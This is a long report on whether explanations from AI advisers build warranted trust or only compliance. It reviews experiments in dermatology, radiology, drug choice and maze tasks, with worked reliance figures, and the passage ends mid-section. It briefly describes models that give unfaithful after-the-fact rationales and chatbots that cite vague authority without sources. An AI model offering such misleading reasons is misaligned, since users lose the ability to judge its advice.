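# Whether explanations from AI systems produce warranted trust or only compliance

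## What trust, reliance and compliance mean, and how they are measured

AI systems that give advice increasingly give reasons for it. A chatbot adds a written rationale to a diagnosis, a lending model lists the facts that counted against an applicant, and developers publish their systems' error rates. Lawmakers and companies ask for this kind of transparency in the hope that people will trust AI advice as much as it deserves and no more. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Some think reasons help people judge advice on its merits. Others think reasons mainly persuade, so that people follow more advice whether it is right or wrong. Still others would base trust on a system's track record and on who is accountable for its mistakes. Part of the disagreement is about words, because psychologists, engineers and health officials use "reliance" and "compliance" differently.

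Suppose a woman photographs a dark mole on her forearm and shows the picture to a chatbot. It replies that the mole is probably harmless because its edge is even, its color is uniform, and it looks smaller than six millimeters across. She decides not to see a doctor. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* reports that one-third of adults turn to AI for health information, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 laypeople and physicians used a similar dermatology tool. Anyone could observe that the woman followed the advice, but what would have to be true for her trust in it to be warranted?

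### Trust and what warrants it

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on an adviser when one could be harmed if the adviser is wrong or dishonest. The woman's case qualifies because an ignored melanoma could kill her. If a dermatologist had already cleared the mole and she had asked the chatbot only out of curiosity, she would have had nothing at stake, so trust would not have been involved. Trustworthiness is the adviser's competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand, whether or not people trust the adviser.

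*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines a person's trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. Warranted trust should therefore rise or fall if the model becomes more or less trustworthy. Trust that would not change is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

Their example is a polished interface. A company with a large budget tends to build both a good model and a good interface, so a user who trusts the model because of its interface will often get good results. But if the model's predictions were badly degraded and the interface stayed the same, that user would still trust the model.

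On this account, to trust a model is always to expect it to do some particular thing, which Jacovi and Miller call a contract. The woman may expect the chatbot to tell melanomas from harmless moles. She may also expect it to keep her photo private, but she needs separate grounds for that. People's willingness to use an advisor also depends on what it would do for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people choose one of three AI advisors, or none, for a series of tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the advisor, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

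Warranted trust can come from seeing that the reasoning is sound or from seeing that the results are good. Jacovi and Miller call trust that comes from reasoning intrinsic. A doctor earns it by citing respectable studies for a recommendation. The user has to understand the reasoning that really produced the answer, and that reasoning has to match what the user already believes good reasoning on the subject looks like. Dermatologists do check edge, color and size, among other signs, but unless the woman knows this, she cannot use the chatbot's reasons to judge its answer, however clearly they are written. On a task that takes expert knowledge, according to Jacovi and Miller, a layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust even from a model simple enough to read in full. This is a problem for using explanations to serve the general public, because people mostly seek advice on subjects where they lack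 expertise.

The explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what led the system to its answer. Suppose the model based its answer on the lighting in the photo and generated the paragraph about edges afterwards. The woman could check that paragraph and still learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

Trust that comes from results is extrinsic. The doctor, for example, may have a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with demanding exams. For an AI model, the evidence can come from experts who vouch for it, its record in real use, or its results on test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. Extrinsic trust is therefore warranted only to the extent that the tested cases resemble the case at hand. A chatbot's success on sharp clinic photographs of pale skin is little evidence of how well it will assess a blurred phone picture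 of dark skin. The woman could have this kind of warrant without understanding the chatbot's reasons. She would need to know how often it misses a melanoma in photos like hers, and her trust would have to depend on that rate.

### Reliance and compliance

Reliance is the behavior of acting on advice, for whatever reason. The woman relied on the chatbot, but she may not have trusted it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on advice. She may think poorly of chatbots and still skip the doctor because the next free appointment is four months away.

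In this report, compliance means following advice for reasons unrelated to whether it is right or its source is trustworthy. For example, a person complies if she follows advice because it reads smoothly, or because her insurer's app keeps prompting her until she taps "accept".

Social psychologists use the word "compliance" more narrowly. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, traced the idea to his doctoral experiment, published in 1953. Seventh-grade students received a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then wrote essays giving their views. Kelman pressed one group hard to support the message, with instructions and the promise of a guaranteed reward, and left another group much freer. The pressed group conformed most in their essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer group had changed their minds most. Kelman concluded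 that public conformity and private acceptance are different processes with different causes.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, distinguished three ways people accept influence. People comply when they accept it to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. They identify when they accept it to keep up a relationship that matters to their sense of who they are, and they internalize when they accept it because it fits their own values. In the experiment, Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation decision. When the speaker's power came from controlling rewards, the students expressed their new attitudes only if the speaker would see their answers. When it came from credibility, they expressed them whether or not the speaker would see, and without any reminder of the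 speaker.

Researchers can therefore test for compliance in Kelman's sense by checking whether people stop following an AI's advice when nobody is watching. A nurse who follows a hospital's AI system only because managers log every override would stop if the logging ended. But private acceptance is not necessarily warranted trust. Someone convinced by a fluent explanation will follow the advice even when alone, so in Kelman's terms they are not complying. They are still complying in the wider sense if the fluency is what convinced them and would have worked just as well for a wrong answer.

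Compliance has other meanings in public health and alarm engineering, and neither implies that anyone followed for bad reasons. In public-health papers, it usually means doing what a doctor or health authority asks, such as finishing a course of tablets, whatever the motive. In this report, that is called uptake. In alarm engineering, an operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds and relies on it by carrying on while it is silent.

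### Four outcomes and two rates

Advice is right or wrong, and a person follows it or rejects it. For a yes-or-no question that leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

One row gives the share of right advice that people follow, and the other gives the share of wrong advice that they follow. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so perfectly calibrated people would follow 100% of right advice and 0% of wrong advice. The gap between the two shares measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a gap of zero means that whether they follow advice doesn't depend on whether it is right.

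An invented example shows why both rates are needed. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether a mole needs a doctor's attention, and the chatbot is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. Without reasons, people follow 60% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. They make 62 correct decisions, 48 by following right advice and 14 by rejecting wrong advice. If the chatbot adds a persuasive paragraph to every answer and both rates rise by ten points, to 70% and 40%, the number of correct decisions rises to 68, with 56 from following right advice and 12 from rejecting wrong advice.

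| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60% | 30% | 62 |
| Persuasive reasons | 70% | 40% | 68 |
| Reasons that expose every error | 60% | 0% | 68 |

Accuracy has improved by six points, but people are no better at judging the advice. The gap between the two rates is still 30 points, and the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling signal from noise, is 0.78 with and without the paragraph. Accuracy rose because people became more willing to say yes to a chatbot that is mostly right. In general, if the adviser is right with probability *p* and both rates rise by *d*, accuracy changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). If the chatbot were right only 40% of the time, the same paragraph would lower accuracy by two points.

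The bottom row of the table shows the outcome people hope for, in which the reasons expose every mistake and have no other effect, yet accuracy is the same 68. Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that two aids can look equally effective on accuracy even though one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less often. If a study reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell the two aids apart.

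Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found something close to the invented case in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's overall verdict along with its verdicts from the photos alone and from the specifications alone. They followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%), but also wrong advice (64.2% against 58.1%). Their accuracy was about two percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase in following advice came in cases where the photo and specification verdicts agreed, even though the cases were arranged so that agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right.

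Written explanations did a little better in the same experiment. They raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate for wrong advice went from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This does not show that explanations improved participants' judgment, because the effect did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. However, a study of this size could easily miss a small difference in either direction.

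The rates count the woman as having followed the chatbot's advice even if she already thought her mole was harmless and the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten just compared final decisions with the advice. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and measured how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice and how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice. The second method requires asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to skip that step, because people may anchor on their first answer and because many real decisions don't include it. The woman, for example, may have had no view of her own before she saw the chatbot's answer.

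The rates are also limited as a measure of trust, because the gap between them shows only how well people judge single answers. Someone who followed every answer in the invented example would make 80 correct decisions, more than in any row of the table. If she did so because she knew the chatbot was right four times in five, and would stop if it got worse, her trust would be warranted, even though she told right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Testing whether people judge the system well takes a different experiment.

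### Why a trust questionnaire cannot show warrant

Many researchers simply ask people how much they trust the system, but these ratings track behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendations at *r* = 0.425, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. Trust scores tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence.

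A better questionnaire would not fix this, because whether trust is warranted depends on what caused it, and a rating records only how much trust there is. Two women may both rate their trust six out of seven, one because she has seen the error figures and the other because she liked the tone. Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and then measure trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted. For the mole chatbot, researchers could swap in a version that misses half of all melanomas but keeps the same tone and layout. If the ratings held steady, that would show that people's trust did not depend on the accuracy of the diagnoses.

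Trust that does not change in a twenty-minute session might still change over a year of use, once mistakes come to light, so a null result from a short study should be interpreted cautiously. Participants also need something at stake, because under Jacovi and Miller's definition, people who rate a system whose errors don't affect them are not reporting trust.

### Explanations and disclosures

Transparency covers both explanations, which give reasons for a particular answer, and disclosures, which give information about the system or its maker. People often confuse the two. The chatbot's remarks about the mole's edge and color are an explanation, while a notice that it misses one melanoma in ten would be a disclosure.

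The most familiar form of explanation is a written rationale. An image model can produce a heat map, which highlights the part of the picture that most influenced the result, or it can retrieve similar cases with known diagnoses. Other methods list how much each fact about the case affected the answer, or state what would have to be different for the answer to change. Many language models also produce a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step working written out before the answer.

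Disclosures include error rates and test results, statements of what a system cannot do, conflicts of interest, and the fact that AI produced a text or decision. Some laws now require them. Developers gather much of this information into standard documents such as model cards, which report a model's performance, and datasheets, which describe the data behind it. A stated confidence ("70% sure") is a borderline case because it concerns a single answer but gives no reason for it. It belongs with disclosures, since it indicates how likely the system is to be wrong.

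The split corresponds roughly to the sources of warrant, since a faithful explanation can support trust in the reasoning and a disclosure can support trust in the results. Much of what chatbots write supports neither. "Dermatologists agree," for example, sounds like evidence but gives the woman nothing to look up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot answer that could in principle be checked. In 31.9% of them, the answer invoked research, experts or some other outside authority. Only 1.33% contained a written-out web address, though the saved records may have lost some sources that users saw on screen.

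### Public health as a comparison

Health authorities have long asked people to act on expert advice that they cannot test themselves. A parent deciding about a vaccine cannot run a clinical trial, and has to decide based on the reasons given, the published figures and the speaker's reputation. Researchers have observed for decades how the public responds when authorities explain, admit uncertainty or keep quiet. People sometimes respond with rumor, meaning unverified accounts, true or false, that circulate where official information is missing, ambiguous or distrusted. AI advice has no comparable history. The comparison stretches the definition of warrant, because Jacovi and Miller apply theirs only to AI models, which have no real intentions, and consider it ill-defined to ask whether trust in a developer is warranted. A health agency has interests and can lie. Still, one can ask whether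 the public's trust would fall if the agency became less competent or less honest. The same question is hard to avoid with AI, because a person who trusts a chatbot's published error rate is trusting the company that published it.

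## The case that explanations let people judge AI advice on its merits

If a chatbot tells a woman only that her mole is probably harmless, she can only accept or reject the answer. If it adds that the mole's edge is even, she can look at her arm. If the edge is ragged, she'll know the chatbot made a mistake, which she couldn't have learned from the verdict alone. The case for explanations rests on checks like this. A reason ties the answer to something the user can see or already knows, so she can adjust her trust according to whether the reason is right.

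She still has to take the chatbot's word that edges matter, so the case is stronger for people who know the subject. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) discusses the example of a doctor who knows where the prostate lies in a scan and can see whether a suspected tumor is inside it. Doctors also expect reasons from one another, so a clinician who wants them from an AI system is holding it to the same standard as a colleague. In a differential diagnosis, for example, doctors list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and weigh each one, partly to avoid settling on the first that fits.

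The hope that explanations would let people judge AI advice on its merits drove much of the research on explainable AI in the 2010s, when the most accurate models had become too complex for anyone to read. If a model diagnosed lung cancer but highlighted a region outside the lung, for example, a doctor would know to ignore the diagnosis. LIME (2016), a well-known method, makes many small changes to an input and records how the results shift to estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. SHAP (2017) uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. Other researchers built models simple enough to inspect directly.

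The experiments that followed were mostly disappointing. Fok and Weld listed 29 comparisons in which people made decisions with the help of an AI's explanations, and asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 they did not. In three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanation let people check the answer in the remaining five comparisons and in none of the others. Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it allows such a check. However, they sorted the explanations after the results were public, which may have made the pattern look stronger than it is. The idea should be tested in experiments where the predictions are made in advance.

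### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept wrong advice are often trying to save effort. Someone given an AI's suggestion can accept it, do the task herself, or check the suggestion. She tends to choose whichever option seems to offer the best return for the effort. Accepting takes almost no effort, but she will be wrong whenever the AI is. An explanation changes her behavior only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

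Vasconcelos and colleagues make the argument in words, but a simplified version in symbols shows when it holds. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, and doing the task alone costs effort *s* and always succeeds. The AI is right with probability *p*. Checking costs *k* and exposes every error, after which the person has to do the task herself. The options are then worth:

- accepting: *pV*
- doing it alone: *V* − *s*
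- checking: *V* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*s*

Checking the AI's answer is better than doing the task alone when *k* < *ps*, and better than accepting its answer unchecked when *k* < (1 − *p*)(*V* − *s*). Here *k* is the effort of checking, *s* is the effort of doing the task alone, *p* is the chance that the AI is right, and *V* is the value of a right answer. The table uses invented numbers, with *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.8.

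| | Accept | Do it alone | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task (*s* = 4), no explanation | 8 | 6 | Same as doing it alone |
| Hard task, explanation slow to check (*k* = 3) | 8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Hard task, explanation quick to check (*k* = 0.5) | 8 | 6 | 8.7 |
| Easy task (*s* = 0.5), explanation quick to check (*k* = 0.5) | 8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

The explanation changes the best choice only when the task is hard and the explanation is quick to check. On the easy task, people do better to work out the answer themselves, with or without an explanation. When the task is hard and the explanation is slow to check, checking it takes a little less work than doing the task, but people still do best to accept the suggestion unchecked, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

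Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile because they raise *V*, while a more accurate AI makes it less worthwhile. If the AI in the table were right 99% of the time, checking on the hard task would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.06, so people might not read even a very clear explanation.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies, in which 731 online workers solved mazes. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and each had four possible exits, only one of them the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

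On the small and medium mazes, highlighted paths made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, people shown highlighted paths accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. The researchers had predicted a benefit on the medium mazes too, but did not find one.

Another group received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which are slow to trace through a maze. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the highlighted path changed color once it had crossed a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people.

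People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could solve mazes alone or take lower pay in return for the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

These results fit the argument well, since the same path helped or failed to help depending on how much work it took to use. But mazes suit the argument unusually well, because everyone knows that a path can't cross a wall, and every wrong suggestion came with a path that did. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution can take impractically long but checking one is quick. If people instead had to say which of three exits was nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would not help, because the user would still have to find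 the other two routes, but that paths to all three exits would.

The same style of explanation can therefore work for one question and fail for another. If an AI highlights the sentence in a trusted reference work that says where Albert Einstein was born, the user can confirm the answer by reading it. But when the question is whether a film review is favorable, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation describes how the AI actually reached its answer, as long as it lets the user check that answer.

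Many of the decisions researchers have studied are more like the film review. A judge cannot confirm at a hearing that a defendant will reoffend, whatever reasons a model gives. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task itself, and says "maybe we need to build some."

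Researchers have since tried to do this for the step-by-step reasoning of language models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find mistakes in solutions to school math problems. People who read plain text found 73.5% of the errors, while those who saw the same steps as an interactive diagram found 85.6% and took 58 seconds per problem instead of 65. But nine in ten of the solutions in the researchers' pool contained an error, so the study provides little evidence on whether the diagrams also made people doubt sound reasoning.

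*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also measured false alarms. Fifty people looked for planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 had written in six formats. In plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound examples. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%. Yet slightly more people preferred the version with a plan (26% against 22%). Each format received only about 50 judgments, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that explanations should not be chosen by asking users which ones they like. These results may not conflict with the diagram result, because Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps, whereas a plan gives people more text to check.

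Even an easy check helps only if people do it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but overreliance persisted. Some used the chatbot itself to verify claims instead of comparing several sources.

Explanations can also make people less likely to read the source documents, which are a better check on the AI's advice. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents behind each verdict with one click. Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the AI also wrote an explanation, and turned to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate.

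### The radiology trial

Doctors know far more about diagnosis than online workers know about mazes, so medicine should be one of the fields where explanations help most. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and included a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per patient. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

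The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4. The advice was either a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Neither the short answers nor the lists produced a statistically significant gain over working without AI.

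Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped because it let doctors assess the advice, then follow it when it was right and override it when it was wrong. They also report how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis when it gave a list, broken down by whether the diagnosis and its explanation were correct.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Short answer | List of five |
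|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.8% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 94.0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | No such cases | 25.0% | 63.3% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with an incorrect explanation | 30.4% | 30.6% | 80.0% |

Doctors resisted wrong diagnoses far better with the step-by-step reasoning than with the lists. The paper suggests that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. But the reasoning did not help radiologists catch more errors than the short answers did. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with a short answer.

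When shown the AI's reasoning, radiologists followed more of its correct diagnoses without clearly following more of its wrong ones. This is a step toward calibrated reliance and counts in favor of explanations. But most of the difference came from cases where the explanation was incorrect. A radiologist could notice a flaw in the reasoning and still agree with the diagnosis, but it is harder to see how flawed reasoning would help her recognize that the diagnosis was right, unless the flaws were minor.

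Part of the gain may simply have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were right in 80% of cases and its short answers in 75%, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so that difference could account for as much as 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

The researchers anticipated this objection. When they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (*P* = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right in all three formats or both wrong in all three. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the short-answer group 89.6%, but the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The researchers respond that this check excludes the cases in which the AI's help made the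 most difference.

The formats also differed in length, with the step-by-step answers averaging 189 words and the short answers 63. Length alone can't explain the result, because the lists were longer still and helped less. But adjusting for the length of the advice, the time radiologists took and the length of what they typed reduced the advantage over the short answers to 2.5 points. Many of the short answers also gave some reasons, so the trial compares more explanation with less rather than with none.

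After adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over working without AI was 15.1 points. The advantage over the short answers was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (*P* = 0.081), and its size is uncertain because the paper prints the same figures for another comparison, apparently by mistake. The paper acknowledges that chance differences in skill may have affected the results because each group had different doctors. It describes the trial as a proof of concept and calls for field studies in routine care.

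GPT-4 is also several generations old, but on its own it was more accurate than any of the radiologist groups. Doctors who accepted every step-by-step diagnosis would have scored 80%, so anything that made them more willing to follow the advice would have tended to raise their accuracy, as the persuasive paragraph did in the invented mole example. That effect would be larger with a newer model that is right more often. We can't tell from the trial whether radiologists would catch such a model's rarer mistakes.

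### Reasons that cite evidence

If explanations help by making advice easier to check, the most useful ones point to something the user can check immediately. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of two trivia tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, each working with two AI systems at a time. On the questions that tested how teams used advice, each team agreed on its own answer, saw both systems' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

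In one round, one system agreed with the players' answer and reported 95% confidence. The other disagreed, with 80% confidence, but its explanation drew on the text of the question. The players trusted that explanation more, switched answers, and were right.

The teams did better than either the players or the AI systems alone, which most of the earlier experiments had not achieved. Players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two systems to believe would have scored 77.6%. But explanations can account for only a little of the improvement. When teams revised their answers, they followed agreement between the two systems in about 55% of cases and an explanation in 4.4%. They were right in 83% of the cases where they followed an explanation, but there were only about 30 such cases.

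The 12% figure is also a correlation. Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations experimentally, and a system may cite clues more often on questions that are easy for it. They examined which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that players would choose its answer. Citing evidence predicted both well. But the best predictor of players' choices was whether the explanation contained quotation marks, which was only a weak sign that the answer was correct.

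## The case that explanations mainly persuade

Some researchers think people respond to most explanations the way the trivia players responded to quotation marks. On this view, people take an adviser's giving reasons as a sign that it is competent, and pay little attention to what the reasons are. The woman with the mole would read about edges and color and decide that the chatbot knows about moles, without checking whether the description fits the mole on her arm.

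If this is right, an explanation should increase agreement with wrong advice about as much as with right advice, as the persuasive paragraph did in the invented mole example. The habit makes some sense, because someone who knows a subject can usually explain an answer better than someone who is guessing. But a language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting almost any answer, so fluency is a much weaker clue when the adviser is a chatbot.

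### Empty reasons

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In a library at the City University of New York, experimenters approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table gives the share of people who agreed.

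| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favor | 24% | 24% | 42% |

When the favor was small, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of agreeing to a favor when given a reason, without attending to what the reason was. When the favor was large, the empty reason had no effect. The real one seemed to help, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

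People often retell the experiment without the second row. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's claim that people accepted "almost any statement that had the general form of an explanation." The first row is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each small-favor group had only 15 or 16 people, so the effect of the empty reason is that 14 people agreed instead of 9. The standard error of that 33-point difference is 14 points, according to the post.

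The same post describes a 1985 paper by Folkes, who ran similar studies at copying machines and got a different result. Her participants paid attention to the reason, agreeing less often when it was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much more modest claim than the one in the retellings.

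Letting a stranger go first also differs from believing advice, because nobody at the copying machine had to judge whether anything was true. Some may have agreed because it is awkward to refuse someone face to face. Still, the large-favor result fits the argument about effort from the maze experiments, where higher pay made people more careful. If both results hold, empty reasons should work best on low-stakes questions and less well on serious ones, such as whether to see a doctor about a mole.

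In 2019 Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a software prototype that gave nutrition advice. Participants reported about as much trust with empty explanations as with real ones. But the study had only 30 participants, and trust ratings cannot show whether anyone followed bad advice as a result.

Two years later, Bansal and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft studied behavior and found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. The maze experiments later narrowed this result by showing that easily checked explanations can reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI it was no surprise that people accepted the AI's answer in an earlier reading comprehension experiment, because checking its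 summary and explanation was as hard as doing the reading. The 2019 and 2021 studies also came before chatbots that write a fluent rationale for everything, so the newer experiments are a better guide to present systems.

### When the advice is wrong

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be the right treatment. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. About half of them also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. Students earned more for putting more weight on the right drug, and made about $15 on average for an hour's session. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on a short test without it. The table shows how much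 weight they finally put on the right drug.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same experiment, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

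Wrong advice did the most damage to students who had started with the right answer. After the AI recommended a wrong drug, they left 35.7% of their points on the right one if the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3% if it came with one. Students who had started with a wrong answer gained the most from right advice, putting 88.4% of their points on the right drug with an explanation and 74.6% without. In both cases, the explanation moved students toward the AI's recommendation.

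Khanna and colleagues describe this with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a student gives drug B a probability *p*, and the AI, whose accuracy is *μ*, then recommends B. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student's new probability for B should be

*pμw* / (*pμw* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4)

with *w* equal to 1. An explanation makes *w* larger, and the better the explanation seems, the larger *w* gets. A student who starts at 30% should go to 82% on learning that an AI with 73% accuracy recommends B. If the explanation doubles the weight she gives the advice (*w* = 2), she goes to 90%.

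The model assumes that explanations for wrong drugs seem just as good on average as explanations for right ones. That makes *w* equally large in both cases and leaves students with no protection against errors. If a wrong drug tended to come with a visibly worse explanation, *w* would be smaller when the AI was wrong, and the explanation would help students judge the advice. Human explanations seem to work like this. Khanna and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch in which people gave one another financial advice. Explanations favored the spread of accurate information, largely because the explanations for correct answers were richer.

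The researchers also estimated from the students' final answers how accurate they were assuming the AI to be. With explanations, students acted as if its accuracy were 88.2% when it was right and 79.2% when it was wrong, both above the true 73%. Students without explanations also overrated it, at 83.9% and 75.8%. Explanations therefore added only about four points when the AI was right and three when it was wrong.

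Some students saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with a percentage for each, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected this to make them more cautious about explanations. But when the AI was wrong, explanations reduced these students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.1 points for students who saw one drug. The paper concludes that a convincing story turns stated uncertainty into false certainty. Yet among students who saw explanations for wrong advice, those who also saw percentages still put more weight on the right drug (11.6% against 7.3%), so their larger drop was from a higher baseline.

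In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy among 111 novice medical students. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanations.

If persuasion explains these results, we might expect more persuasive writing to have a larger effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 online participants, who judged whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

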